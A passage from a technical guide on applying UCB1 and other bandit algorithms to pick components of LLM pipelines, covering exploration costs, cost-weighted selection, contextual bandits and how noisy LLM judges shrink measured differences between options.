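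A single run can still differ a good deal from the prediction. If the weaker option's pass rate is 0.70 and its observed average is one standard error too high or too low, it gets about 310 or 200 trials instead of 250.

### More than two options

With several options, let h be the best option's bonus at the end of the run. An option with gap Δ then gets about 2 ln T / (h + Δ)² trials, and a few lines of code can find the h that makes the counts add up to T. For solver variants A, B and C, with gaps of 0, 0.10 and 0.20, h is 0.145 after 1,000 tasks. A gets about 654 tasks, B 230 and C 116, for an expected loss of 46 successes. The theorem's upper bound on this loss is 830, which is more than the 200 successes that would be lost by sending every task to C.

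If there are five options and the best one leads the other four by 0.05, UCB1 gives the best option about 272 of 1,000 tasks and each of the others about 182. It loses 36 successes, compared with 40 for an even split. The proven limit of about 22,000 trials per weaker option doesn't constrain this run, because it exceeds the total number of tasks. UCB1 would need about 15,400 tasks before the best option had received half of them.

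Han and colleagues find that the usual logarithmic formula for regret is accurate only when the gaps between options are well above √(K ln T / T), for K options and T tasks, in units of the noise that the bonus allows for. With five options and 1,000 tasks, that is about 0.19, a larger difference than most teams can expect between reasonable candidates. The problem is worse with the 81 planner-solver pairs from the previous section. Splitting 1,000 tasks evenly gives each pair about 12 trials, after which its bonus is still 1.07, more than the whole range of the reward. A team with that many options should cut the list before going live.

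### Small gaps and when to stop

Halving the gap between two options quadruples the trials needed to tell them apart but halves the loss from each wrong choice, so the losses in the table rise and then fall. Kalvit and Zeevi calculate that the worst loss for two options over T tasks approaches 0.319 × √(T ln T), at a gap of about √(3.5 ln T / T). That is 27 lost successes at a gap of 0.16 for 1,000 tasks, and 97 at a gap of 0.06 for 10,000 tasks.

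UCB1 never stops exploring, so the team has to choose the smallest difference, δ, that it cares about. By Hoeffding's inequality, if two options differ by at least δ and get m trials each, the chance that the worse one comes out ahead is at most exp(−mδ²). Setting this bound to 5% gives m = 3/δ², or 1,200 trials each for δ = 0.05. The bound holds even for the noisiest possible rewards. For pass rates around 0.75, the usual normal approximation gives about 1/δ², or 400 trials each.

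A workable rule follows.

1. Before starting, write down the smallest difference that would justify switching components.
2. Give each option about 1/δ² trials.
3. Stop and use the leader. If its lead is smaller than δ, use whichever option is cheaper or easier to maintain.

With more than two options, the 5% has to cover every comparison with the best one, so each option needs more trials. The relevant gap is the one in reward, which an unreliable judge makes smaller than the gap in true quality.

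Whether a test is worth running depends on how many tasks remain after it. With 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, a test of two options uses 800 tasks and leaves 200. Picking the better option for those 200 tasks 95% of the time instead of 50% gains 200 × 0.05 × 0.45 = 4.5 successes on average, so choosing by coin toss would have been nearly as good. With 100,000 tasks, the same test gains more than 2,200 successes.

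When the real gap is larger than δ, the team can stop earlier. Epsilon-LUCB, one of the algorithms in AgentOpt, keeps testing the leader and its strongest challenger. It stops once the challenger's upper confidence limit exceeds the leader's lower limit by no more than a chosen tolerance. A team could apply the same check to a UCB1 log. Han and colleagues prove that ordinary confidence intervals for UCB1's averages become accurate in long runs, despite the adaptive sampling, because the trial counts are predictable, though they note that this can take a long time. Checking after every task would add many chances of a false stop, so a few checkpoints fixed in advance are safer.

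### Ways to spend less

UCB1's bonus is larger than necessary for most pipelines. It allows for more noise than a score between 0 and 1 can have, and it doesn't account for scores varying less when an option nearly always passes. Several rules correct one or both of these faults. In the formulas below, V is the observed variance of an option's rewards.

| Rule | Bonus or ceiling | Next choice after 30 trials | Trials of B in 1,000 | Successes lost |
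|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | √(2 ln t / n) | C | 249 | 25 |
| Constant of 1 | √(ln t / n) | B | 187 | 19 |
| Constant of 1/2 | √(ln t / 2n) | A | 130 | 13 |
| UCB1-Tuned | √((ln t / n) × min(1/4, V + √(2 ln t / n))) | A | 84 | 8 |
| UCB-V | √(2V ln t / n) + 3 ln t / n | C | 265 | 26 |
| KL-UCB | highest pass rate compatible with the record | A | 102 | 10 |

The third column applies each rule to the record of A, B and C from the first section (9 of 12, 7 of 10 and 5 of 8 passes). The last two columns apply the equal-index calculation to A and B alone, with true pass rates of 0.80 and 0.70. The figures in those two columns are rough guides because the proof covers only the plain square-root bonus, and luck matters more as the bonus shrinks.

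The simplest way to reduce exploration is to lower the constant. Dividing it by four has the same effect on the trial counts as doubling every gap. This saves trials in nearly every run but does damage in a few. Han and colleagues show that when the bonus grows too slowly, the regret of a typical run can be far below the average, because a few disastrous runs dominate the average. A team that tried a smaller constant in ten simulations would probably see only the improvement. For rewards between 0 and 1, the lowest value that the proofs support is slightly above 1/2.

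Auer and colleagues introduced UCB1-Tuned in the same 2002 paper as UCB1. It did better than UCB1 in nearly all their simulations, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. In the example above, the cap of 1/4 always applies, so UCB1-Tuned is equivalent to UCB1 with a constant of 1/4, which is too small for the proofs to apply.

UCB-V has a proven regret bound and makes good use of low variance in long runs, but the second term of its bonus is large when an option has had few trials. At a pass rate of 0.75 and t = 1,000, its bonus is smaller than UCB1's only after about 97 trials of an option, and it saves no trials in the example.

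KL-UCB is the best supported of the group for pass-or-fail rewards. It replaces the bonus with a direct question about each option: how high could its true pass rate be, given its record? The answer is the largest q for which

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln t,

where p is the observed pass rate. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly a true rate of q would explain an observed rate of p. Han and colleagues trace this kind of index to a 1987 paper by Lai. Unlike UCB1's ceilings, q never exceeds 1. After 30 trials it is 0.962 for A, 0.953 for B and 0.939 for C. The advantage grows at high pass rates. For options that pass 95% and 90% of tasks, the weaker one gets about 115 of 1,000 tasks under KL-UCB and 357 under UCB1. Computing q takes a short numerical search, which costs nothing next to a model call.

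Thompson sampling replaces the ceiling with a pass rate drawn at random for each option from a distribution based on its record, Beta(passes + 1, failures + 1). It then uses the option with the highest draw. It has no constant to tune and often explores less than UCB1, but it can split trials unevenly when options are nearly equal. Kalvit and Zeevi proved that if two options always succeed, the first is equally likely to receive any number of the tasks, from none to all. UCB1 would divide them about evenly. In simulations of 10,000 trials with identical options, the split under Thompson sampling became more erratic as pass rates rose. An uneven split between identical options loses no successes, but it may leave one option with too few trials for any later comparison. A UCB rule is therefore a better choice for a team that wants to use its log to compare options.

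Dropping an option outright saves the trials that a bandit would keep giving it. AgentOpt's default method, Arm Elimination, tests all remaining options in rounds and removes any whose upper confidence limit is below the lower limit of the best one. With 95% Hoeffding limits for each option, it would typically remove C after about 185 trials of each. The team can then stop maintaining C as well. However, a dropped option is not tested again, even if it improves or the tasks change.

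Results from before release can also replace some live exploration. Suppose the team has already run A and B on 200 stored tasks each and starts UCB1 with those results. In the next 1,000 live tasks, B gets about 112 instead of 249, and the loss falls from 25 successes to 11. This works only as far as the stored tasks resemble the live ones. If B did unusually well on the stored tasks, UCB1 first has to correct for 200 misleading trials. Counting the stored results as, for instance, 50 trials instead of 200 limits that risk.

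### Searching a fixed test set

If all the testing happens before release, the team can fix the number of trials in advance and use them all to find the best option. UCB-E is a variant of UCB1 designed for this. Its index is an option's average reward plus √(a / n), where a is a constant and n is the number of times the option has been tried, so the bonus does not grow while other options are being tried. After the last trial, the rule returns the option with the highest average.

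The *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* applies UCB-E to a grid with one row for each model combination and one column for each test question. At each step, the algorithm runs the combination with the highest index on a batch of questions that combination has not yet answered. The AgentOpt developers compared UCB-E with their other search methods on four benchmarks, averaging over 50 random seeds. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, the mathematics pipeline (MathQA), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BFCL (calling software functions over several turns). Each cell below gives the accuracy of the combination found and the money saved relative to running the whole grid.

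| Method | GPQA (9 options) | BFCL (9) | HotpotQA (81) | MathQA (81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 74.8% | 70.0% | 74.3% | 98.8% |
| UCB-E, 20% of the grid | 73.9%, saves 62% | 69.9%, saves 69% | 73.5%, saves 76% | 98.4%, saves 72% |
| UCB-E, 50% of the grid | 74.8%, saves 11% | 70.0%, saves 14% | 74.3%, saves 55% | 98.8%, saves 28% |
| Arm Elimination | 74.1%, saves 24% | 69.4%, saves 12% | 73.2%, saves 67% | 98.8%, saves 58% |
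| UCB-E with predicted scores, 20% | 73.7%, saves 76% | 69.3%, saves 77% | 65.3%, saves 71% | 91.9%, saves 67% |
| Random search | 68.6%, saves 63% | 67.1%, saves 63% | 72.3%, saves 74% | 98.2%, saves 74% |
| Proposal by a language model | 74.8%, saves 48% | 44.0%, saves 96% | 34.1%, saves 96% | 95.8%, saves 95% |

UCB-E reportedly comes close to the best accuracy while spending 62% to 76% less money on evaluation than brute force. It ran 80% fewer evaluations, but they cost more than average because UCB-E concentrates on the combinations that score well, which tend to contain the expensive models.

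This is also why UCB-E saves almost no money on GPQA and BFCL when it covers half the grid. Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 71% of the brute-force cost on BFCL and 52% on GPQA, and with only nine options, half the grid is enough to run Opus on nearly every question. Adaptive search therefore saves the most when there are many options and the budget is tight. Even at the 20% budget, a search saved at most $89 on any of the four benchmarks, so a team with 81 options and a few hundred questions may reasonably pay for brute force to get a complete table.

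Random search runs a random subset of the combinations on every question. On the two large grids, it came within 1.3 points of UCB-E at about the same cost, because many combinations there are close to the best. With nine combinations, it tried only three and fell three to five points behind. UCB-E's lead over the other adaptive methods was also narrow. On HotpotQA, Bayesian optimization, which uses results from tested combinations to predict how untested ones will perform, reached 73.3% for 20 cents less than UCB-E. The AgentOpt paper calls UCB-E the strongest method in its results and Arm Elimination the most consistent in its conclusion.

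The clearest failure was the version that predicted scores. It follows *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024), which first scores a random sample of the grid, fills in the missing cells with a statistical model, and then tests the option with the highest predicted average plus a margin for uncertainty. AgentOpt's version used a very simple model that predicted each score by multiplying one number for the combination by one for the question. On HotpotQA, the accuracy of its final choice fell as it scored more of the grid, from 67.8% with a tenth to 65.3% with a fifth and 59.8% with three tenths.

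*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) points out that this approach violates the assumptions behind standard confidence limits, because every new score changes the predictions for all the other cells and the choice of which cell to score next depends on earlier predictions. Plain UCB-E avoids the problem by using only observed scores.

### Including the price of each model

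A trial of an expensive model costs more than a trial of a cheap one, and UCB1 ignores the difference. ShinkaEvolve, the program-improvement system that Lange and colleagues developed, has a selector that takes price into account. Sakana AI's *UCB1 Bandit LLM Selection*, a page of the system's documentation, gives the score of each model as

(1 − w) × (scaled reward + exploration bonus) + w × cheapness.

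The weight w runs from 0 (reward only) to 1 (price only). Cheapness is 1 for the cheapest model and is inversely proportional to price, so a model that costs ten times as much gets 0.1. Another setting subtracts a small margin from the average cost of models with few trials, so the selector uses optimistic estimates of their price as well as their quality.

Sakana AI suggests a w of 0 to 0.2 for users who care mostly about results, 0.3 to 0.6 for a balance, and 0.7 to 0.9 for tight budgets. The balanced settings favor cheap models more than the name implies. For example, suppose two models have had the same number of trials, but one costs ten times as much as the other. Ignoring the small cost margin, the expensive model ranks first at w = 0.5 only if its scaled reward is at least 0.9 higher, which is almost the entire range. The required lead falls to 0.3 at w = 0.25 and 0.1 at w = 0.1.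 A team can work out its own w by deciding how much extra reward would justify the higher price and solving for the weight at which the scores tie.

The selector also differs from UCB1 in sometimes choosing at random. At the suggested setting of 0.2, one proposal in five goes to a model other than the current winner throughout the run. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of proposals, which would be wasteful if each model's usefulness stayed constant. In program improvement, a model's usefulness changes as the code gets better, and the random choices keep the records of the other models up to date. *MadEvolve* reports that bandit selection worked better than fixed weights for this reason.

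### A separate choice for each type of task

The best solver for arithmetic may not be the best for geometry. A team can run a separate bandit for each task type, but each must explore separately. With two options whose success rates differ by 0.10, a single bandit loses 25 successes over 1,000 tasks. If the tasks fall into five types of 200 and the same option is best for all five, five separate bandits lose 36 in total. With 20 types of 50 tasks, 20 bandits lose 41, close to the 50 that an even split would lose.

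Separate bandits do better when the best component differs between task types. Suppose A leads by 0.10 on three of the five types and B leads by 0.10 on the other two. The overall gap is then only 0.02, and a single bandit sends 440 tasks to B. Compared with using the best component for each type, the single bandit loses about 49 successes and separate bandits lose about 36. Separate bandits are therefore worth using only if the team has reason to expect the ranking to reverse between types and each type has at least a few hundred tasks.

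Contextual bandits are designed to reduce the number of trials needed by sharing information between similar tasks. They represent each task as a list of numbers and use it to predict each option's reward. LinUCB predicts with a linear formula, and NeuralUCB with a neural network. Both add a bonus to the predicted reward when the combination of task and option differs from those already tried.

*CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, October 2026) tests such methods. Its system generates a pool of workflows, each a small program that combines model calls, code execution and voting, and then learns which workflow to use for each question. A neural network predicts success from numerical representations of the question and the workflow's code, and a separate linear formula supplies the exploration bonus. The system chooses workflows at random for the first 100 training rounds. All workflows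 used GPT-4o-mini.

To see what each part contributed, the researchers swapped the selection rule and measured accuracy on MATH (competition problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks).

| Selection rule | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Random workflow for every question | 47.99% | 81.64% |
| Neural network trained on random trials | 52.59% | 82.34% |
| Greedy (same network, no bonus) | 52.63% | 83.93% |
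| LinUCB | 52.59% | 82.11% |
| NeuralUCB | 50.41% | 82.05% |
| CB-Orchestrator's own rule | 53.87% | 84.05% |

Greedy selection did surprisingly well, which Sun and colleagues attribute to their training setup. It never runs the same workflow on the same question twice, so even a greedy rule has to try other workflows. When they allowed repeats on MATH, greedy selection fell to 51.89%, while their own rule scored 54.03%. The comparison with repeats is more relevant to a live pipeline, where nothing forces a greedy rule to try alternatives.

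The differences are small given the size of the test sets. On MATH, which had 486 test questions, the 1.2-point difference between greedy selection and the full rule amounts to six questions. On MBPP the difference is less than one question. The results show that a learned choice beats a random one on MATH. They are weaker evidence for one exploration bonus over another, or for choosing a workflow question by question. According to Sun and colleagues, LinUCB settled on a single workflow for all questions and still came within 1.3 points of the full system on MATH.

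Training also used a large share of the total tokens. On MATH, 400 training rounds used 1.5 million tokens and led to an accuracy of 52.4%, while 800 rounds used 3.2 million and led to 54.4%. Another 800 rounds more than doubled token use without improving accuracy. Answering the test questions took 2.3 million tokens, fewer than the 800 rounds of training, so the method suits pipelines that will handle many more tasks than they trained on.

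A selector trained on one kind of task can sometimes be reused on another. Sun and colleagues applied the workflows and selector from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, directly to MATH and scored 53.6%, almost the same as with training on MATH. When they transferred from MATH to GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.7%, and retraining the selector on GSM8K recovered most of the loss.

### Letting a language model do the exploring

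An LLM that coordinates a pipeline could also decide when to try a neglected component. In the July 2026 test by Choi and colleagues, described in the first section, Qwen-7B locked in on the worse of two peers in half of its runs, as often as if it had chosen by coin toss at the start of each run. Its regret was 20.0 with a plain prompt and 13.5 with the UCB formula in the prompt, compared with 9.8 for UCB1 in code. When a calculator supplied the finished scores, the model nearly matched the code. It could therefore act on the rule but could not reliably do the calculation every round.

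Choi and colleagues ran this comparison only on the 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-5, which they tested only with the plain prompt, explored somewhat more than the other models. Even if a model computed the formula correctly, using it would add a model call to every task.

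## Measuring and reducing random error in judge scores

Many of a judge's mistakes affect every option alike. For example, the judge may be equally likely to pass a wrong answer from solver B or solver C. Such errors favour neither solver, but they shrink the measured difference between them, so the bandit needs more trials to find the better one. Errors that differ between options can reverse the ranking and need a separate test.

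### Three sources of variance

One solver's scores vary for three reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, the solver may answer the same task well once and badly the next time, and the judge may give the same output different verdicts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two and calls them data noise and prediction noise. A judge adds a third term:

variance of a score = variance between tasks + variance between runs on one task + variance between judgments of one output.

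A team can measure all three by repetition. For pass-or-fail scores, the variance is half the share of pairs of repeated scores that disagree.

1. Judge each output twice. Half the share of outputs with conflicting verdicts is the judge's part.
2. Run the solver twice on each task and judge each output once. Half the share of tasks with conflicting verdicts is the judge's part plus the solver's.
3. Compare scores from different tasks. Half the share of conflicting pairs is the total, which for a pass rate p equals p(1 − p).

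Suppose a solver's judged pass rate is 0.72, repeated judgments of the same output conflict on 10% of outputs, and repeated runs of the same task conflict on 24% of tasks. The judge's variance is half its disagreement rate, or 0.05. Half the disagreement rate between runs is 0.12, which includes the judge's variance, so the solver's is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. The total variance is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20, which leaves 0.08 for differences between tasks. For graded scores, half the average squared difference replaces half the disagreement rate.

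Teams often measure noise by rerunning a whole benchmark several times and reporting the spread. Wang points out that this misses the first term, because every rerun uses the same tasks. The repeated judgments in step 1 similarly miss errors that the judge makes every time. At temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, a judge will seldom change its verdict on an output, but that verdict may still be wrong. To find these errors, a team needs outputs whose correctness it already knows.

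### How a pass/fail judge narrows the gap

Let θ be the share of a solver's outputs that are correct. The judge passes a correct output with a probability equal to its sensitivity, and a wrong one with a probability of 1 − specificity. So

judged pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

= (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity).

The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels when one option's rate is subtracted from another's:

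observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap.

Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and wrong outputs equally often. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the pass-rate equation the classical misclassification relationship. Epidemiologists have long used it to estimate the prevalence of a disease from the results of an imperfect test.

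Take a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025). Its J is 0.6. Solver variants B and C have true qualities of 0.70 and 0.60, so their judged pass rates are

B: 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.72

C: 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The gap between the solvers has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06. The judge overrates both solvers, but it overrates C, the weaker one, by more because C produces more wrong outputs that the judge can pass by mistake. Lee and colleagues show that this judge overrates any solver with a true quality below 0.75 and underrates any solver above it.

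The number of trials needed to tell two options apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so this judge requires about 2.8 times as many (1/0.6²). A test that needed 100 trials of each solver now needs about 280. Dividing the observed gap by J restores its size but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed, because it also magnifies the noise. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

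In a live run, the loss at first grows by less than a factor of 2.8. By the equal-index calculation, UCB1 sends 249 of 1,000 tasks to the weaker of two options when the gap in judge scores is 0.10, and 332 when it is 0.06. Each of those tasks loses 0.10 in true quality in either case, so the loss rises from 25 successes to 33. Over 100,000 tasks it rises from about 173 to 404, which is closer to a factor of 2.8.

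UCB1's guarantee still holds for the judged reward, because judge scores are still bounded rewards with fixed averages, but the gap is now J × Δ instead of Δ. As long as J is positive and the same for every option, the option with the highest judged average also has the highest true quality. The main term of the limit on the weaker option's trials is 8 ln T / (JΔ)². Multiplying this by the true loss on each trial, Δ, gives the main term of the bound in true quality, 8 ln T / (J²Δ). This is 1/J² times the figure for a perfect judge but still grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

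### Choosing a judge for comparisons

J is also the right measure for choosing between judges. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* against the usual measures because they depend on how common correct outputs are. As with verifiers, a judge that passes everything looks good when most outputs are correct. If 90% of outputs are correct, this judge beats one with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 on accuracy (90% against 88%) and on F1, another common classifier score (0.95 against 0.93). Yet its J is 0, and it would give every solver the same perfect record. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges in the same order as J.

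Fiedler measured J for two real judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, on two smaller models' answers to mathematics and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, and on the biology questions both judges had a much lower J for one answering model than for the other. A J of 0.67 multiplies the number of trials needed by 2.2, and a J of 0.09 multiplies it by more than 100. The confidence interval around 0.09 included zero, so the judge's scores in that case may have contained no useful information.

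Estimating J requires labelled examples of both correct and wrong outputs. With 100 of each, a measured J of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.055. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.49 to 0.71, which puts the multiplier between 2.0 and 4.2. That is precise enough to reject a useless judge or to plan a test, but not to choose between two judges with similar J values.

Many judges give graded scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. If each output is still either correct or wrong, the same derivation works, and the factor becomes the average score of correct outputs minus the average score of wrong ones. This difference can be very small. The two Qwen verifiers that Hajihashemi and Shen tested on MATH gave wrong answers an average rating of about 0.83. Even if they had rated every correct answer 1, the factor would have been about 0.17, and UCB1 would have needed about 35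 times as many trials as with a perfect judge.

Converting graded scores to pass or fail at a cut-off can help. The factor for a graded score equals the average of J over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, so the best single cut-off is always at least as good. If wrong answers cluster around 0.83 and correct ones around 0.95, passing everything above 0.9 may recover most of the difference. The advantage is specific to rules like UCB1, whose bonus is sized for scores that use the whole range. It also disappears when quality is a matter of degree, as with essays, because the cut-off then discards useful information.

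*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit that chooses how to rewrite a question before a model answers it. A judge's verdict has 60% of the weight in the reward, and two measures of overlap with the reference answer share the rest. On 1,000 answers labelled by people, the reward reached an AUC of 0.973, meaning that a random correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one about 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the reward separates right answers from wrong ones, but AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every correct answer earned 0.55 and every wrong one 0.50, the AUC would be 1 even though the averages differed by only 0.05. A team that uses UCB1 should therefore check the difference in averages too.

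### More tasks, more judgments or the same tasks

The variance split shows what each remedy can achieve. With n tasks, R runs per task and K judgments per output, the variance of a solver's average score is

(task part + solver's part / R + judge's part / (R × K)) / n.

Random error in the average score comes from differences between tasks, between runs of the same task, and between judgments of the same run. Using more tasks reduces all three, more runs per task reduce the last two, and more judgments per run reduce only the last. Testing both options on the same tasks removes the error due to task differences from the comparison, to the extent that both options find the same tasks hard.

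The table below gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the observed gap between two solvers with the parts measured above (0.08, 0.07 and 0.05). The last column assumes that difficulty affects both solvers equally, which is the best case.

| For each solver | Different tasks | Same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run, one judgment | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 tasks, one run, four judgments | 4.0 | 2.9 |
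| 200 tasks, four runs, each judged once | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 800 tasks, one run, one judgment | 2.2 | 1.7 |

With an observed gap of 6 points, the first row leaves considerable doubt about which solver is better. Quadrupling the judge calls barely helps if the solvers have different tasks, because the judge contributes only a quarter of the variance. If tasks are plentiful, a second judgment is better value than a new task only when a solver run costs more than about six judge calls. If both solvers have the same tasks, the threshold falls to about three, because the judge then accounts for a larger share of the remaining variance.

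Wang found similar improvements on real benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points before the difference was significant under an unpaired test. Comparing them problem by problem or averaging over repeated runs each reduced that to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks and model pairs, randomness in the answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. Rerunning the solvers on a small test set can therefore be worthwhile when new tasks are hard to find.

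UCB1 sends each live task to only one option, so comparing options on the same task requires a stored test set or extra runs whose outputs no user sees.

Repeated judgments also help UCB1 less than the table suggests. Averaging four judgments of each output doesn't change any option's expected reward, so the gap is still 0.06. UCB1's exploration bonus doesn't depend on how much the scores vary, so the weaker option will get about 332 of 1,000 tasks whether the judge scores each output once or four times. The observed averages do become more reliable, which makes individual runs less erratic and the final choice safer. In a long run, a rule that uses the observed variance, such as UCB-V, can use the lower noise to try the weaker option less often.

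### Giving more judgments to uncertain outputs

A team that pays for repeated judgments doesn't have to spread them evenly across outputs. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) treat each output as an option in a bandit problem where the goal is to estimate every score accurately. Their method first judges every output the same number of times to estimate how much its scores vary. It then repeatedly judges the output with the highest ratio of variance to judgments so far, using a cautiously high estimate of the variance. An output that always gets the same score soon stops being selected.

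To test the method, Saha and colleagues collected 30 ratings for each of 1,000 outputs from two small models and replayed them at random. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, the largest error on any output was 0.291 with 100,000 judgments split evenly and 0.265 with 50,000 allocated adaptively. The researchers summarise the saving as roughly half, but in four of the eight combinations of model and rating criterion, the adaptive method with half the budget was less accurate than the even split with all of it.

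Their setting also differs considerably from a bandit's. A budget of 50,000 judgments averages 50 per output, and the initial phase, which judged every output equally often, used about 20 of those. The method minimises the largest error on any single output, whereas a comparison of solvers depends on the average over all outputs.

To minimize the largest error for any output, the number of judgments each output gets should be proportional to the variance of its scores. To minimize the error in the average, it should be proportional to their standard deviation, which spreads the judgments more evenly. If one output's scores have four times the variance of another's, it should get four times as many judgments under the first aim and twice as many under the second.

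*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that when judges differ in price, the best judge for an output is the one with the lowest product of price and variance. A judge that costs one cent per call and has a variance of 0.20 beats one that costs ten cents and has a variance of 0.04, because averaging ten calls to the cheaper judge costs the same ten cents and reduces the variance to 0.02. The proof assumes that both judges are right on average and that their errors are independent from call to call. Averaging doesn't remove an error that a judge repeats on every call, so the rule is safe only for judges already checked against labelled outputs.

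### Comparing two outputs directly

A judge can compare two outputs for the same task and pick the better one, instead of scoring each output separately. The best evidence for this approach comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). That study is about picking the best of several outputs for a single prompt, which is a different decision from the one UCB1 makes.

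Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the dataset supplied a reference score for each. The correlation between judge and reference scores was 0.47 over all responses, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response with the highest judge score gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would give. Landesberg calls this percentage recovery.

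The overall correlation was misleading because it came largely from differences between prompts, which accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the judge's scores and four fifths of the variance in the reference scores. Recognising that some prompts lead to poor responses from every model raises a judge's correlation, but doesn't help it choose among responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so it gave both responses the same score in 67% of same-prompt pairs.

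Landesberg then gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs of responses and asked which was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores had tied but the reference had a preference, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner in the direct comparison, and 78.5% of those picks were correct. So the judge could often detect a difference that its separate scores did not show. However, the pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response, which raised the recovery figures.

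Pairwise judging did not keep this advantage when the judge chose among four responses by comparing every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge and 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% with pairwise comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores, although the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. In a 40-prompt trial with GPT-5, recovery was 68.6% with pairwise comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. These samples are small, and 79.8% is far from the 21% in the main study, so the set-ups may not be comparable. Pairwise judging still needs to be tested on the decision the team will use it for.

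Ties and weak preferences are less of a problem when results are averaged over many prompts. A tie gives no basis for choosing between two outputs, but it contributes nothing to an average, and a weak tendency to prefer the better output adds up over hundreds of tasks. In the 7,000 pairs, counting a tie as half right, the judge agreed with the reference 60.5% of the time with separate scores and 80.6% with direct comparison. Suppose solver B's output is better than C's on 60% of tasks. With ties split evenly, the judge would then prefer B on about 52% of tasks with separate scores and 56% with direct comparison. Both methods would eventually identify the better solver, but to hold the chance of C coming out ahead to 5%, a team would need about 620 tasks with separate scores and 170 with direct comparison.

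The warning about overall correlation does apply here. Landesberg considers it often appropriate for ranking whole models, but a judge that recognised only how hard each task was would also have a high correlation, and it would give two solvers the same average score on the same tasks. A team that checks its judge before using it as a reward should therefore measure the judge's agreement among outputs for the same task, using solvers of similar strength. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad responses, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart.

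Pairwise verdicts can be turned into a UCB1 reward by running a fixed baseline solver on every task and giving the chosen option 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. This doubles the number of solver runs. If outputs are simply right or wrong, it also halves the gap between options' average rewards, because an option with pass rate p averages 0.5 + (p − b) / 2 against a baseline with pass rate b. Halving the gap quadruples the trials needed, so pass-or-fail scores are better for such tasks unless the judge is much more accurate in comparisons. Pairwise rewards make more sense for summaries or plans, where most outputs are acceptable but differ in quality.

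A win rate also ignores the size of each win. A solver that is slightly better than its rival on 60% of tasks and far worse on the rest will still win on this measure. Judges can prefer whichever output comes first, so they should see each pair in both orders.

Finer scores can reduce ties without comparison against a baseline. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) replaces the single score a judge writes with an average of all the scores it might have written, weighted by the model's probability for each. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an ordinary judge tied 26.7% of pairs with one score each and 5.5% with scores averaged over 16 repeats. The weighted average produced no ties. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't expose, but Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround.

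### When the judge repeats its mistakes

Kwok and colleagues also measured how much repeated scoring helps once ties are gone. Their verifier scored the successful attempt at a task above a failed one in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation, and in 77.5% when it averaged 16. Splitting the question into three (does the attempt meet the requirements, is the output in the right form, do the logs show errors) raised accuracy to 78.3%. Repetition reduces the random part of the error in proportion to the number of calls, but it does not reduce an error that the judge makes every time.

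A majority vote is the usual way to combine several pass-or-fail verdicts. Unlike averaging, it can change J and so widen the gap. If the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 made independent errors on every call, a majority vote would have a J of 0.76 with three calls and 0.90 with nine. Going from one call to nine would reduce the multiplier on trials from 2.8 to 1.2.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how far real judges can be from that ideal. The study used existing verdicts from eight LLM judges on a Llama model's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Each call went to a judge drawn at random, and the majority verdict determined the result.

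| | One call | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.507 | 0.534 |
| Correct answers accepted | 0.931 | 0.955 |
| J | 0.424 | 0.421 |

Voting used nine times as many judge calls and did not change J. It accepted slightly more correct answers but also slightly more wrong ones. A bandit would still need about 5.6 times as many trials as with a perfect judge.

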